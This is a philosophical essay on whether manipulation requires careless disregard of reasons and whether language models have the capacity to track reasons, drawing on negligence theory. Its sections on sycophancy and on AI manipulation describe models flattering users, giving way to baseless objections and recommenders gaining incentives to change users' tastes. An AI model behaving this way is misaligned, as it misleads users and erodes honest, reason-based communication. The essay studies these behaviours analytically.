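# Carelessness as an unused capacity, and whether language models can track reasons

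## What it means to be careless about reasons

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what makes it different. Some hold that manipulators hide what they are doing, others that they trick or pressure people. Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation* (2021), proposed that manipulators are careless in that they pick whatever works on people, without regard to whether it shows those people any reason to do what the manipulator wants. In this debate, a reason is a consideration that counts in favour of believing, feeling or doing something.

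A later article, *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024), describes a digital health assistant that looks through a user's recent purchases and tells her, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". The user may well have reasons to eat differently. Suppose she has high blood pressure and the meal was very salty. The message mentions neither. It makes her feel bad, which may get her to order something else next time.

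If her sister had sent the message, it would be easy to understand what was careless about it, because the sister knew about the blood pressure and could have mentioned it, but tried to shame her instead. It is harder to know what carelessness would mean for a program. Perhaps the program could have taken something into account and did not. Or perhaps it is more like a smoke alarm, which isn't careless when it wakes a baby, because it can't take the baby into account.

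### Klenk's definition

Klenk states the view for a manipulator M and a person S. M aims to manipulate S if and only if both of these hold:

- M aims for S to do, think or feel something (call it b) by means of some method m; and
- M disregards whether m reveals to S whatever reasons there may be for S to do, think or feel b.

The first condition excludes accidental influence. A very tall man who intimidates people without meaning to does not manipulate them. The second condition expresses the idea of carelessness. In Klenk's explanation, the manipulator wants S to do b, uses m to get S to do it, and would have used m even if m had not shown S her reasons. The manipulator does not have to think any of this consciously.

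In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a manuscript on the same theme, Klenk explains what it takes to reveal a reason. A method reveals reasons if it makes a person more likely to do what the reasons support because she recognises them. It is not enough that she happens to do the right thing. Arguments can reveal reasons, but so can a picture or a display of emotion, so the definition does not condemn every appeal to feeling. An assistant that alarmed the user about her blood pressure might reveal a reason to her, provided that the danger was real. The wording of a message therefore shows little about whether it is manipulative. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" can belong to a guilt trip or to an innocent conversation, and that we have to know how the words came about to tell which.

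The disregard in the definition concerns the means of influence, not its outcome. A car salesman who sincerely believes that his customer needs the car still manipulates if he would have used the same pitch whether or not it helped the customer see why. For the same reason, Klenk counts many parents of small children as manipulative, along with officials who arrange people's options for those people's own good. They care whether the person has reason to do the thing, but they choose the method because it works. So the health assistant can be manipulative even if its makers want users to be healthy.

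Klenk rejects the view that carelessness concerns the outcome instead, meaning that a manipulator does not care whether the change he brings about is reasonable for the other person. A marketer who puts up a poster listing the actual benefits of a new medicine does not manipulate the people who walk past, even if he does not care about all their aims. If he had to care, only altruistic or mutually beneficial influence would count as non-manipulative.

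The definition is also morally neutral, although "manipulative" and "careless" are both reproaches in ordinary speech. In 2021 Klenk suspected that careless influence is often permissible, as with young children, and he accepted that a great deal of ordinary selling would count as manipulative without being wrong for that reason. In his 2024 article he is more critical and calls manipulation "morally dubious", but he leaves open whether it is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises an objection to another broad definition that applies here too, which is that treating the concept as neutral only shifts the difficulty to explaining which manipulation is objectionable and why. Still, because the definition is neutral, one can ask whether the health assistant was careless without first deciding whether anyone deserves blame.

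### From "careless" to "indifferent"

An influencer who is careless in this sense can still take a lot of trouble. A fraudster may spend a week weighing every word of a text message to a parent that seems to come from their distressed child. He is careless only about whether the message shows the parent any reason to send money. In his blog post *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) recalls that the word "carelessness" too often made people think of the lazy, when the typical manipulator is a schemer who plans ahead. He now calls his account the indifference view.

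The post also discusses a harder case for the view, from the philosopher Moti Gorin. A politician gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks arguments will win her the election. Klenk thinks she is still manipulating them in a sense, since she cares only about what works. Some people will disagree, because the voters did get the arguments and can judge them. But accepting Klenk's verdict means accepting that carelessness depends on how a person chooses a message, and that a message full of good reasons can still be careless.

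*Interpersonal Manipulation* uses a third word, "negligent", and the three words carry different assumptions. People usually call someone careless or negligent when that person could have taken care, but they call the sea indifferent without implying that it could have cared. Changing the term to "indifferent" therefore dropped the suggestion of ability, although Klenk's stated reason for the change concerns laziness, not ability. He has also restated the view in terms of the function of a method of influence, so that it can cover systems without intentions. "Careless" is still the more useful word for asking about capacities, because it makes the assumption of ability explicit.

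Gorin had already made a related proposal in 2018, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that manipulation is a process of influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". In an earlier article, *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), he argued against the common view that manipulators must bypass or subvert the reasoning of the people they influence. In one of his cases, a man stands to inherit from a cousin who believes that life without God would not be worth living. The man presents the cousin with the most powerful arguments he can find against the existence of God, hoping that the cousin will accept them and kill himself. The cousin's reasoning works properly throughout, but Gorin still considers the case manipulation.

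Tracking reasons means changing one's answer or conduct when the reasons change, but not when only the wording, the source or the pressure changes. Suppose, for example, that a doctor has told the health assistant's user to gain weight. If the assistant now approves of the heavy meal, its messages track her reasons at least to some extent, but they don't if it sends the same rebuke because rebukes keep people using the app.

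The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the obvious objection that it is unclear which reasons Gorin's proposal refers to. Reasons can be objective or subjective, moral or prudential, and they can conflict. It may have been the user's birthday, and she may have thought a salty dinner well worth it. Klenk's definition has the same problem, because nobody can tell whether a method reveals a person's reasons without some view of which reasons she has. Experimenters can partly avoid the problem by using questions with known answers, such as sums, where there is little dispute about what counts as a reason for an answer.

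### Two senses of "disregard"

Whether a program can satisfy the definition depends mostly on the verb "disregards", which has two senses. A driver who disregards a red light fails to attend to something he could have attended to. A thermostat disregards humidity only in the weaker sense that it doesn't respond to it. Klenk's phrasing in 2021 fits both senses. He describes the manipulator's "intentional lack of care", which requires the ability to care, but also a "lack of intention" to reveal reasons, which is true of both the driver and the thermostat.

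The ambiguity matters near the end of the same article, where Klenk doubts that machines have the capacity to aim at revealing reasons. He writes that most artificially intelligent machines cannot grasp causality, let alone the more intricate relation of one thing's being a reason for another, and so he sees an obstacle in principle to machines' ever influencing people without manipulating them. This inference works only if "disregards" has the thin sense. In the fuller sense, a machine that cannot aim at revealing reasons cannot disregard them either, so the same premise supports the conclusion that it cannot manipulate anyone.

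By 2024 Klenk himself had acknowledged the risk that, on his view, generative AI might be manipulative by necessity. The view would then not help anyone tell legitimate uses of such systems from illegitimate ones. He also took his premise about causality from a 2018 book, which predates the chatbots now in use, so new evidence is needed to determine whether the premise applies to them.

This raises two questions. The conceptual one is whether carelessness requires a capacity that the careless party has but fails to use. The empirical one is whether language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have that capacity. If carelessness requires the capacity and the models lack it, then the assistant in the example was not careless, whatever else was wrong with it, and any carelessness was on the part of the people who built or deployed it. If the models do have the capacity, the assistant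 itself might have been careless. If carelessness requires no such capacity, then tests of what models can do matter much less than why the assistant produced that particular message.

Klenk's definition concerns the capacity to be guided, when influencing someone else, by whether the influence shows that person her reasons. This is easy to confuse with the capacity to respond to reasons oneself, which means forming different beliefs or acting differently when the considerations for and against change. The fraudster responds to reasons very well, since he studies the evidence about his victims and drops a plan when it stops making sense. But he never decides what to send based on whether the victim can see any reason to pay.

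The separation is less complete in the other direction. A museum guide who has never quite followed a famous proof might still present it in a particular way because visitors say that way made them see why the theorem is true. She doesn't need to fully grasp the reasons she reveals, but she would almost certainly need some responsiveness to reasons, because without it she couldn't tell a visitor who had understood from one who was only nodding along.

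If a language model keeps a correct answer when given a bad objection, that is evidence that it responds to reasons. It does not show that anything in the model selects messages to people because those messages reveal reasons to them. Failure would be evidence against both abilities, because a model that could not tell a good objection from a bad one would probably also struggle to pick out the messages that show people good reasons.

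### Language models and sycophancy

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function that often has many billions of adjustable values. It takes some text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first pretrain the network on an enormous amount of text, adjusting the values to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next. To write an answer, the program picks a token according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

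Pretraining produces a network that continues text, and developers train it further to turn it into an assistant. Klenk summarises a method that Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022. People write sample answers, and the developers train the network to produce answers like them. People then rank several of the network's outputs, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, on these rankings so that it can score new outputs. Finally, they adjust the first network by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, so that its outputs score higher. Many developers now also use rewards that need no human judge, for instance by rewarding the network when it answers a mathematical problem correctly or writes code that passes its tests.

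In early 2024, Klenk wrote that applications like ChatGPT could not yet tune their output towards any goal other than predicting text, and he treated optimisation for influence as a future development. This seems to understate the effect of training on human rankings. A reward model trained on those rankings gives high scores to whatever raters liked, regardless of why they liked it. A language model can then earn reward by giving clear explanations, which raters like, and perhaps also by telling raters that they are right.

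Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user beyond what the evidence supports. A sycophantic model praises a weak essay once the user says he wrote it. Or it correctly tells a user that fruit juice contains a lot of sugar, then apologises for being wrong when he replies only that he doesn't think so. Training on human approval is a plausible cause, though probably not the only one. The model may apologise because it had little grasp of the reasons for its first answer, so that any objection would have changed it. Or it may have been able to tell that the user had offered no reason, and given way anyway. The text of the exchange could be the same in both cases.

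## The view that carelessness is a capacity left unused

The capacity reading is the view that being careless requires having a capacity to respond to reasons and not using it. Two chatbots might make the same needless apology, one because it cannot tell a good objection from a bad one, and the other despite being able to. If this view is correct, only the second chatbot could have been careless.

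The best support for this view comes from an older debate about negligence, which is roughly the harm or risk that people cause by taking too little care. In *Negligence*, Amaya places it between intentional and accidental wrongdoing. In Amaya's example, Annie invites a friend with a peanut allergy to lunch and fries the chicken in peanut oil. If she remembers the allergy but uses the oil anyway because she is running late, she is reckless. If her roommate has filled the olive oil container with peanut oil, and Annie has no reason to suspect it, she isn't at fault. She is negligent if she forgets about the allergy, or remembers it but doesn't connect peanut oil with peanuts. Philosophers find such cases puzzling because most people would blame Annie even though she did not choose to do anything wrong.

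### Hart on "I just didn't think"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a conversation over a broken vase. One person says "I just didn't think", and the other replies that he should have thought. Hart believed most people would agree with the second. As Greenberg explains in *But What Does that Say About Me?*, Hart was arguing against sceptics in criminal law who held that people deserve punishment only if they intended the harm or at least foresaw it. These sceptics thought that punishing negligence meant punishing people without fault.

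Hart answered that responsibility depends on whether people had, when they acted, the normal physical and mental capacities to do what the law requires, and a fair opportunity to use them. Many people already thought that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. Hart added that this ability includes mental capacities, such as the capacity to think before acting, to remember what one has to do, and to tell a dangerous situation from a harmless one. Someone who did not notice a danger may still have been able to avoid it, because he was able to notice it.

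The same condition explains when "I just didn't think" is a good excuse. Hart accepted it if there was evidence that the person's memory or other faculties were defective, that he could not distinguish danger from safety, or that repeated instructions and punishments had made no difference to him. In other cases, Hart thought, we can say that he could have thought about what he was doing, and say it as confidently as we say of a deliberate wrongdoer that he could have done otherwise. (What "could have" means here is a difficult question of its own.)

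Hart was writing about crime, but his test is easy to apply to influence. Suppose the sister who shamed the health assistant's user about her salty meal later says she just didn't think. That is a poor excuse, because she knew about the blood pressure and had time to write whatever she liked. It would be much better if a head injury had left her unable to tell how other people would take her words.

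### Control over what one is not thinking about

Rudy argues in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance* that people can control something that never crosses their minds, because the control that matters for responsibility consists in having certain abilities, whether or not they use them. On this definition, a person has direct control over something if and only if she has the abilities needed to make it happen and a fair opportunity to use them.

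The "something" need not be an action. People can't remember a fact or notice a detail just by deciding to, but they have the ability to do both, so in Rudy's sense they control whether they do. Rudy takes a list of such abilities from the philosopher Randolph Clarke, including turning one's attention to a matter, raising a question in one's mind, remembering, and thinking at the right time of things that need doing. Rudy adds the abilities to recognise moral considerations and to act on them. A person has a fair opportunity to use these abilities if nothing in her situation, such as extreme fatigue or coercion, makes using them excessively difficult.

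In one of Rudy's cases, Jill plans to bake a cake for her son's birthday party and phones the other parents to ask about allergies. One parent, Rob, says his daughter is severely allergic to nuts. Jill hangs up, turns to other tasks, forgets what Rob said and puts nuts in the cake, and the girl goes into anaphylactic shock. Jill is not a forgetful person, so she had no duty to take precautions beforehand, such as painting a warning above the oven or having her husband text her every ten minutes. Rudy holds that she is still to blame, simply because she could have remembered and has no excuse for not remembering.

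Clarke relies on the same capacities but draws a narrower conclusion. In his example, his wife asks him to pick up milk on the way home, and he forgets because he is absorbed in a philosophical problem. Clarke thinks he is to blame for not getting the milk. But he denies, as Rudy notes, that people can be directly responsible for the failure to remember itself. The disagreement matters less for influence, because sending someone a message is an action, and both philosophers think people can be directly responsible for their actions.

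Rudy's reason for thinking that Jill could have remembered is a presumption that seemingly normal adults have the relevant abilities even when they don't use them. Evidence can defeat this presumption. For example, a surgeon who forgets to check a patient's chart might turn out to have a neurological disease, to forget the chart nearly every time, or to be on her third twelve-hour shift in a row. The presumption makes sense because we know a great deal about what normal adults can do. We have no comparable knowledge about a new computer program, so anyone who calls a program careless in this sense has to show first that it has the capacity.

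### Raz on malfunction

Joseph Raz, whom Hart mentored, also based responsibility on capacities, but not on whether the person could have acted otherwise on the occasion. According to Greenberg, Raz held that we are responsible for what results from our powers to respond to reasons, both when they work and when they malfunction. A driver who forgets to check his brakes and runs into the car ahead did not forget for a reason. His powers failed to bring the right thought to mind when he needed it, and Raz still attributes this kind of failure to him.

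Raz limited this responsibility in two ways. He did not hold people responsible when something such as sleep, drugs or amnesia blocked or suspended their powers. He also required that the action fall within the person's "domain of secure competence", meaning the things they can do easily. If the driver is developing dementia, and remembering the brakes would have taken a superhuman effort, he is not responsible for forgetting them.

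Greenberg explains secure competence with a rugby player, adapting an example by the legal philosopher Ori Herstein. The player scores from 90 per cent of her kicks but regularly misses from inside her own half, where she succeeds only now and then. Herstein suggests counting as competence only what falls within a person's stable rate of success, so a miss from her own half would not be a failure within her competence. Language models can likewise handle a problem well on one attempt and badly on the next. On Herstein's version of Raz's view, an occasional good answer would not show that a task lies within a model's secure competence.

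Raz also thought that people would want to be responsible for their lapses because much of their self-respect depends on using their own powers competently. A driver who accepts that forgetting the brakes was his failure also affirms that he is able to remember such things. If he insisted that he couldn't help it, he would be claiming a disability.

### Ayars and the bridge

The views described so far may count too many capacities. Ayars (2021), in *Blaming for Unreasonableness*, gives the example of Sarah, a cheerleader who has to catch her teammate Jane after a flip. Sarah is strong enough, has caught Jane many times and makes every effort, but this time her muscles fail and Jane falls through her grip. Sarah could and should have caught Jane, but it still seems wrong to blame her.

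Ayars concludes that only rational capacities matter, meaning the capacities to recognise reasons for believing, wanting or intending something and to adjust one's beliefs, desires and intentions accordingly. Muscular strength isn't one of them, and Ayars doubts that memory is either. Resolving to remember something is like setting an alarm clock and hoping that it goes off. When someone sees why a task matters, fully intends to do it and then forgets, Ayars regards the lapse as a "glitch", closer to Sarah's muscles than to bad reasoning. Ayars treats the lapse differently if the person forgot because he had failed to see how important the task was. Ayars would probably blame Jill, who took the trouble to phone all the parents, less than Rudy would.

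Ayars's main example is a case of bad reasoning. Marie, an experienced engineer, is in charge of a stress test that involves placing weights on a bridge. Closing the bridge during the test is costly and inconvenient, so the rules leave it to the engineer to judge whether the risk is significant. Marie always closes a bridge when she believes that a test is too risky, and she usually judges correctly. This time, the bridge is old and the load is heavy, and the evidence that she should close it is extremely clear. Her training makes her fully capable of drawing that conclusion, but she doesn't draw it. The bridge collapses and kills a pedestrian.

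Ayars describes the case so as to rule out the suspicion that Marie did not care enough. Marie wasn't lazy and didn't talk herself into a convenient conclusion. She had no duty to ask for advice, because the rules left the decision to her. Perhaps it was a sunny day. People often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and disasters come to mind less easily in good weather, which would have made the problem slightly harder for Marie, but not too hard. Ayars adds that we can imagine her rechecking her estimate and making the same mistake each time.

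Ayars thinks Marie is to blame, although much less than someone who kills on purpose. Marie's good intentions only partly excuse her, because she could have known better and, given her evidence, should have. Ayars concedes that the argument isn't decisive, and accepts that serious punishment probably also requires a lack of proper concern.

Ayars explains the verdict by distinguishing attributability from blameworthiness. An attitude, such as a belief or an intention, is attributable to a person if and only if, while forming and holding it, she had the capacity to assess the reasons for and against it and to adjust it accordingly. She is blameworthy if and only if she acts wrongly and her act expresses an unreasonable attitude that is attributable to her. Marie's belief that the test was safe is unreasonable and attributable to her. The same is true of the intention of a man who kills out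 of malice, whether he fails to see that he has conclusive reason not to kill or sees it and kills anyway. The unreasonable attitudes of very young children and animals do not make them blameworthy, because they largely lack the capacity to assess reasons.

### Extending the argument to influence

These philosophers were not writing about manipulation, but their work suggests an argument for the capacity reading:

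1. Someone who influences another person carelessly disregards whether the influence reveals reasons to her.
2. To disregard something is to fail to take it into account, which is more than simply not responding to it.
3. Something fails to take a consideration into account only if it had the capacity to do so and a fair opportunity to use that capacity.
4. Taking into account whether an influence reveals reasons requires a capacity to respond to reasons, because one has to recognise what would show the other person her reasons and choose one's means accordingly.
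5. Therefore, careless influence requires a capacity to respond to reasons that the influencer had, had a fair opportunity to use, and did not use.

The view starts from Klenk's definition of manipulation, which does not say what disregarding something involves. Revealing reasons also seems to require some responsiveness to reasons, since even the museum guide needed some.

The claim that disregarding is a kind of failure is more contentious, because it relies on the fuller sense of the word, which fits the driver at the red light but not the thermostat. Defenders of the capacity reading can say that this is what people usually mean when they call someone careless. They can also point out that their reading removes Klenk's worry that generative AI is manipulative by necessity. If carelessness requires an unused capacity, whatever is careless could have taken care, so nothing is careless by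 necessity.

The argument applies to people who plan their wrongs as well as to people who are careless. Klenk's typical manipulator plans ahead, so he is more like the Annie who knows exactly what is in the oil than the Annie who forgot. Hart's condition covers both cases, because he required that anyone who is punished had the capacity to do what the law demands, even if they broke it on purpose. The fraudster who poses as a distressed child knows that his message gives the parent no real reason to send money, and he could take that into account if he wanted to.

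The problem is the claim that there is no failure without the capacity. Hart was concerned with punishment, and Rudy and Ayars with blame. Klenk's definition is morally neutral, so a condition on blame does not automatically apply to it.

### From blame to carelessness

This gap is important because an excuse can remove blame without changing what the person did. A cashier who empties the till at gunpoint has a good excuse, but he did hand over the money. Similarly, someone with a failing memory might have been careless, with her incapacity as an excellent excuse. Civil law gives this suggestion some support. Courts generally ask what a reasonable person would have done, so a defendant can count as negligent even if he did his best. Greenberg also thinks it implausible that a civil defendant can owe compensation only if his negligence reflects badly on him.

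One way to close the gap is to look at how people define negligence before any question of blame comes up. According to Amaya, legal scholars commonly define it as a failure of due care. When researchers asked lay people for a definition, a common answer was that negligent behaviour is careless. Amaya describes the negligent person as someone who has enough information to act as she should, or easy access to it, but fails to bring it to mind. This description already includes something close to a capacity, and it explains why Annie wasn't negligent when her roommate had secretly switched the oils. But a person can have information within reach without being able to use it, as a toddler may when he hears every word about the peanut allergy.

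Rudy offers a stronger connection, based on the principle that "ought" implies "can". On this principle, a person must be able to do something to have an obligation to do it, and not only to be blamed for failing. If carelessness means not taking the care one ought to take, then someone who cannot take that care is not careless and needs no excuse. This argument works well for surgeons and engineers, who have duties of care. It works less well for Klenk's concept, because he doesn't claim that influencers always ought to reveal reasons. Parents who coax a toddler into a coat may be careless in Klenk's sense without neglecting any duty.

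The capacity reading therefore needs cases in which someone is careless without breaking a duty, and chess provides some. A strong player who leaves her queen where a pawn can take it has moved carelessly. If a child who learned the rules this morning does the same, he has made a bad move, but it would be odd to call it careless before he has learned to look for such threats. Neither player has wronged anyone or needs an excuse, but the ability to see the threat seems to make the difference. Ayars's notion of attributability may explain why. We can trace the strong player's mistake to how she used her abilities on that occasion, while the child's mistake shows only that he doesn't have them yet.

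This supports the idea that carelessness requires an unused capacity, at least as people ordinarily use the word. It does not show that leaving a capacity unused is always careless. In the version where Marie rechecks her estimate and gets it wrong every time, she leaves a capacity unused and Ayars blames her, but "careless" seems the wrong word for someone who took that much care. The chess example also does not refute someone who uses "careless" as a technical term for influence that does not respond to whether it reveals reasons. They can accept that their usage differs from the ordinary one and still insist that it picks out what is worrying about manipulation.

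### The sceptics about negligence

Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy deny that an unused capacity makes anyone blameworthy. Their argument is a regress, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* sets out. In Rosen's example, a surgeon orders type B blood for a type A patient because she neglected to double-check the chart. She harmed the patient in ignorance, so she is to blame for the harm only if she is to blame for her ignorance. Because people can't choose what they believe or remember, the sceptics infer that she is to blame for her ignorance only if it came from an earlier failure for which she is to blame, such as not checking the chart.

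But she probably forgot the chart rather than deciding to skip it. In that case she was ignorant again, and the same argument applies to this ignorance. Perhaps she should have asked a colleague to remind her, but she may not have thought of that either. According to the sceptics, she is to blame only if at some point she consciously did something she believed was wrong. Zimmerman and Levy think that such moments are rare. Rosen stresses that they are hard to identify, because someone who knowingly acts against her own judgement looks much like someone who has just talked herself out of that judgement.

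Rudy replies by rejecting the assumption that people never have direct control over their ignorance. If the surgeon was able to remember the chart and nothing seriously interfered, she had the control that matters, and the regress ends with her forgetting the chart. Rudy admits that this won't convince a determined sceptic, who can insist that control means conscious choice. His argument is for people who want to keep most of their ordinary judgements about blame and want to know how.

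The capacity reading doesn't depend on who wins. The sceptics demand more than a capacity, since a person who knowingly does wrong must at least be able to recognise that it is wrong. They can also call the surgeon careless and merely deny that she is to blame. But if carelessness is so independent of blame, then theories of blame offer less support for the capacity reading, which has to rely more on examples like the chess players. (Greenberg, following the legal theorist Andrew Simester, makes a separate complaint, that an unused capacity is not enough for blame.)

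Moore (2011) poses a more difficult challenge in *Punishing the Awkward, the Stupid, the Weak, and the Selfish*, which examines five explanations of why negligence might deserve blame. One is the unused capacity to notice the risk. The others are a defect of character, a culpable failure to avoid or get rid of such a defect, a flawed use of practical reasoning, and a deliberate violation of rules about known precautions. Moore grants that each can justify blame in some cases, but argues that none does so in every case people regard as negligence, and that none shows why inadvertently creating an unreasonable risk is blameworthy in itself.

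If carelessness is equally mixed, some influence might be careless because of the influencer's character rather than an unused capacity. The two often go together, though. A selfish salesman who never asks himself whether his customers understand the contract is usually able to ask, and his selfishness explains why he doesn't. The difficult case is a salesman so hardened by years of selling that he has lost the ability to notice when customers don't understand. Rudy and the sceptics agree that blame can sometimes be traced to an earlier time, so a defender of the capacity reading could say that the salesman was careless when he let himself lose that ability, but many people would say that he is careless now.

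### The least able systems

The health assistant could come in two versions. The old version has a list of fifty messages and sends whichever one most often precedes a healthier order. It cannot tell what any of them means. The new version runs on a language model, and we can assume for the sake of argument that it can tell that a warning about salt would show the user a reason and that a rebuke would not. Both versions send her the rebuke. On the capacity reading, only the new one can be careless. Improving the product has therefore exposed it to a criticism that the old version escaped, and a company can avoid that criticism by keeping its product simple.

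Part of this consequence is less strange than it sounds. Babies cannot be rude, and children become able to be rude by learning what politeness is. If a trainee who had never learned to assess bridges had run Marie's test, people would question the decision to put him in charge rather than call him a careless judge of risk. Raz's idea of secure competence also means that a small improvement need not make a system careless. If the new assistant could recognise a good reason only now and then, like the rugby player kicking from her own half, then missing one would not yet be a failure within its competence.

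The old assistant may still have been unfit for the job, and the people who chose it may have been careless. Rudy discusses a surgeon who nearly always forgets to check charts. She may have a further duty to ask her colleagues for reminders. If she also forgets every duty of this kind, Rudy is inclined to excuse her, unless her obliviousness comes from a lack of commitment to her work. A simple program cannot arrange its own reminders, so this duty falls on its makers. They could have found out how their messages affected people and written better ones. A company that keeps its product simple to avoid criticism has thought about the matter, and may come close to the conscious wrongdoing that the sceptics require.

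This reply is weaker when the makers did nothing wrong. Suppose they tested the old assistant as thoroughly as anyone could reasonably expect and could not have known how its messages would affect this user. On the capacity reading, nobody was careless. The user still gets a rebuke that the program picked because rebukes work, and she still learns nothing about her blood pressure. If we call influence careless to warn people about the messages they receive, it is a serious drawback that the same message, picked for the same effect, counts as careless only when the system that sent it could have done better.

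## The views that no capacity is needed, or that a capacity is not enough

On the capacity reading, only the more capable of the two health assistants can have been careless, although both sent the same rebuke. On the functional reading, by contrast, abilities don't matter, and influence is careless whenever revealing reasons does not explain why the means of influence was selected. On the concern reading, an unused ability is not enough for carelessness, because being careless means caring too little about something that matters.

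### What a message is for

The functional reading comes from Klenk's 2024 article, which looks for a definition of manipulation that also works for systems without intentions. On one popular view, manipulators intend to trick people. Klenk thinks that a website owner may act manipulatively without this intention if she is indifferent to how her page gets results. For example, she might turn on automated A/B testing, in which software shows visitors different versions of a page and keeps whichever version sells most. The winning page might make a subscription very tiring to cancel, even though she only wanted sales.

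In that case, an owner at least wanted something. To cover systems themselves, Klenk considers the function of a means of influence. For example, the function of the "watch next video" option on a video site may be to get viewers to do something, such as keep watching. If its function is not to reveal reasons, Klenk would classify it as manipulation, even if nobody intends anything. He notes that goals don't require intentions either, since we can ascribe goals to animals, automated systems and even simple tools.

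Suppose a woman has just watched a video about fixing a bicycle brake, and the site offers her another about adjusting the cable. She has good reason to watch it. On the functional reading, the offer is still careless if the system picked the second video because people who watch the first tend to stay and watch it. The system would have offered her a video of cyclists crashing if that had kept more people watching.

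Klenk says little about what gives something its function. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because somebody designed it for that. Nobody designed the heart, but philosophers often say it is for pumping blood, not for making a thumping noise, because pumping helped animals survive and so explains why hearts exist. Training a neural network resembles natural selection, since it keeps the changes that lead to better scores. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is similar enough to satisfy theories of representation that require an evolution-like process.

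A system can be designed for one purpose and selected for another. A company may have added the "watch next" option to help viewers find things worth watching, but trained the system behind it to maximise viewing time. For the functional reading, selection seems to matter more. The designers' plans explain why the site has the option, but not why this woman got this video, because no designer chose it.

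It can be hard to say what a process selects for, though. A gardener who replants the seeds of her sweetest tomatoes may end up with yellow ones if the sweetest happened to be yellow, even though she selected only for sweetness. When developers train a language model on human ratings, an explanation may score well because it helped the rater see why the answer was right, or only because it looked thorough. If it scored well because it helped, revealing reasons is part of what explains the model's habit of explaining things. Otherwise, any reasons it revealed were a by-product, like the tomatoes' colour.

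Someone could object that even a model with this better history resembles Gorin's politician, who gives voters arguments only because arguments win elections. Training would have kept flattery instead if the raters had preferred it. But evolution also preserved the heart's pumping only because it helped animals survive and reproduce, and we still say that hearts are for pumping. A defender of the functional reading could make the same argument about clear explanations, but would then have to disagree with Klenk about the politician.

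Another complication is that training adjusts the values in the network rather than selecting messages, and the network may then produce a new message. That message has to inherit its function from the tendencies that produced it, and there may be several of these, with different histories.

Klenk suggests comparing what a system sent with what it would have sent if it had aimed to reveal reasons to that user, and treating a discrepancy as an indicator of indifference. The health assistant would fail this test, since it could have mentioned salt and blood pressure. However, a system might also fail because it is bad at explaining things, even if training selected it for explaining them, and the politician would pass the test.

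### Other definitions that do without intent

AI researchers have faced the same problem and have partly followed biologists, who often call an animal's signal deceptive without assuming that the animal intends to create a false belief. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, define manipulation by language systems in a similar spirit. A system's communication is manipulative if a person registers it and responds in a way that

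- benefits the system; and
- results from bypassed rational deliberation, from a faulty mental state such as a false belief or an inappropriate emotion, or from pressure, meaning that the system makes it costly not to comply.

Kenton and colleagues define benefit to a language model in terms of its training objective. A response benefits the model if, for example, it leads to a higher reward. This lets them distinguish manipulation that the objective encourages from error.

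Kenton and colleagues' definition depends on what happens in the person who receives the message, whereas Klenk's depends on why the system used that means of influence. On Kenton and colleagues' definition, the politician did not manipulate her voters, because they deliberated properly. A guilt trip that the user ignores isn't manipulation either, because the user never responds in the way the system's objective favours. On Klenk's view, both can be manipulation.

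Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition may be too broad. It includes frightening pictures of the effects of smoking, and perhaps jokes that depend on a brief false belief. They accept this because, for safety, they would rather know about all such behaviour. Klenk objects that a definition that lists alternatives inherits the faults of each one and doesn't explain what they have in common.

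In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) examine four possible ingredients of a definition of manipulation (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) but do not settle on a single definition. They concentrate on manipulation that the designers did not intend. On their account, a system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases its reward, or reduces its error score, during training. A recommender that maximises its total reward over many recommendations has an incentive to change its users, because making their tastes more predictable may bring in more reward later.

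They add that one can't always infer the incentives from the objective, as Kenton and colleagues suggest. A model might learn guilt trips by imitating people on the internet, in which case the problem comes from the training data. Incentives also don't fully determine how a system behaves. It may have had too little training to pursue an incentive, or it may do something manipulative by chance.

For this reason, Carroll and colleagues see some value in including intent. They say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective, and they stress that this is not a claim about minds or moral status. Without such a condition, they argue, a definition includes accidents, such as when a system trying actions at random while it is learning happens to do something covert, harmful and well rewarded. Researchers could test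 whether a system plans its influence by changing how its actions affect people and checking whether it adapts in a way that preserves its influence.

The functional reading can exclude the random action without mentioning intent, because no process had yet selected the action for its effect. But planning still matters to this reading, because a system that plans can find a way of influencing someone that training never rewarded. Its training history may not explain why it used that method, so one has to look at the plan. Planning also makes the system's abilities relevant again, because under one definition of intent that Carroll and colleagues discuss, the system must foresee that its action will cause the result.

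### Is a lack of guidance enough?

Many cars chime until the driver fastens her seat belt. The chime works by annoying her, not by showing her how dangerous accidents are, so on the functional reading it is careless influence. A defender of the capacity reading will object that the chime disregards her reasons only in the sense that a thermostat disregards humidity, which it cannot detect. On this view, the functional reading describes a lack of guidance, which is extremely common, and labels it a failing.

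The obvious reply is that Klenk never meant his concept to imply blame. On this reading, calling the chime's influence careless, or indifferent, only describes how it works. Klenk adds that we may sometimes choose between definitions partly for practical or moral reasons, though he leaves open how much those reasons should count. A company trying to build an assistant that doesn't manipulate people can use a definition that doesn't mention intentions, even if nobody knows whether the assistant has any.

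This reply is harder to accept because Klenk has not always written that way. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) calls manipulation "a kind of negligence in revealing reasons to others" and says that it violates a norm. His example is Iago, who leads Othello to believe that his wife is unfaithful. Klenk calls this influence negligent and treats it as an injustice to Othello. If careless influence always violates a norm, the defender of the capacity reading can ask how a chime could be subject to one. The functional reading fits better with Klenk's other articles, which do not make wrongness part of the definition.

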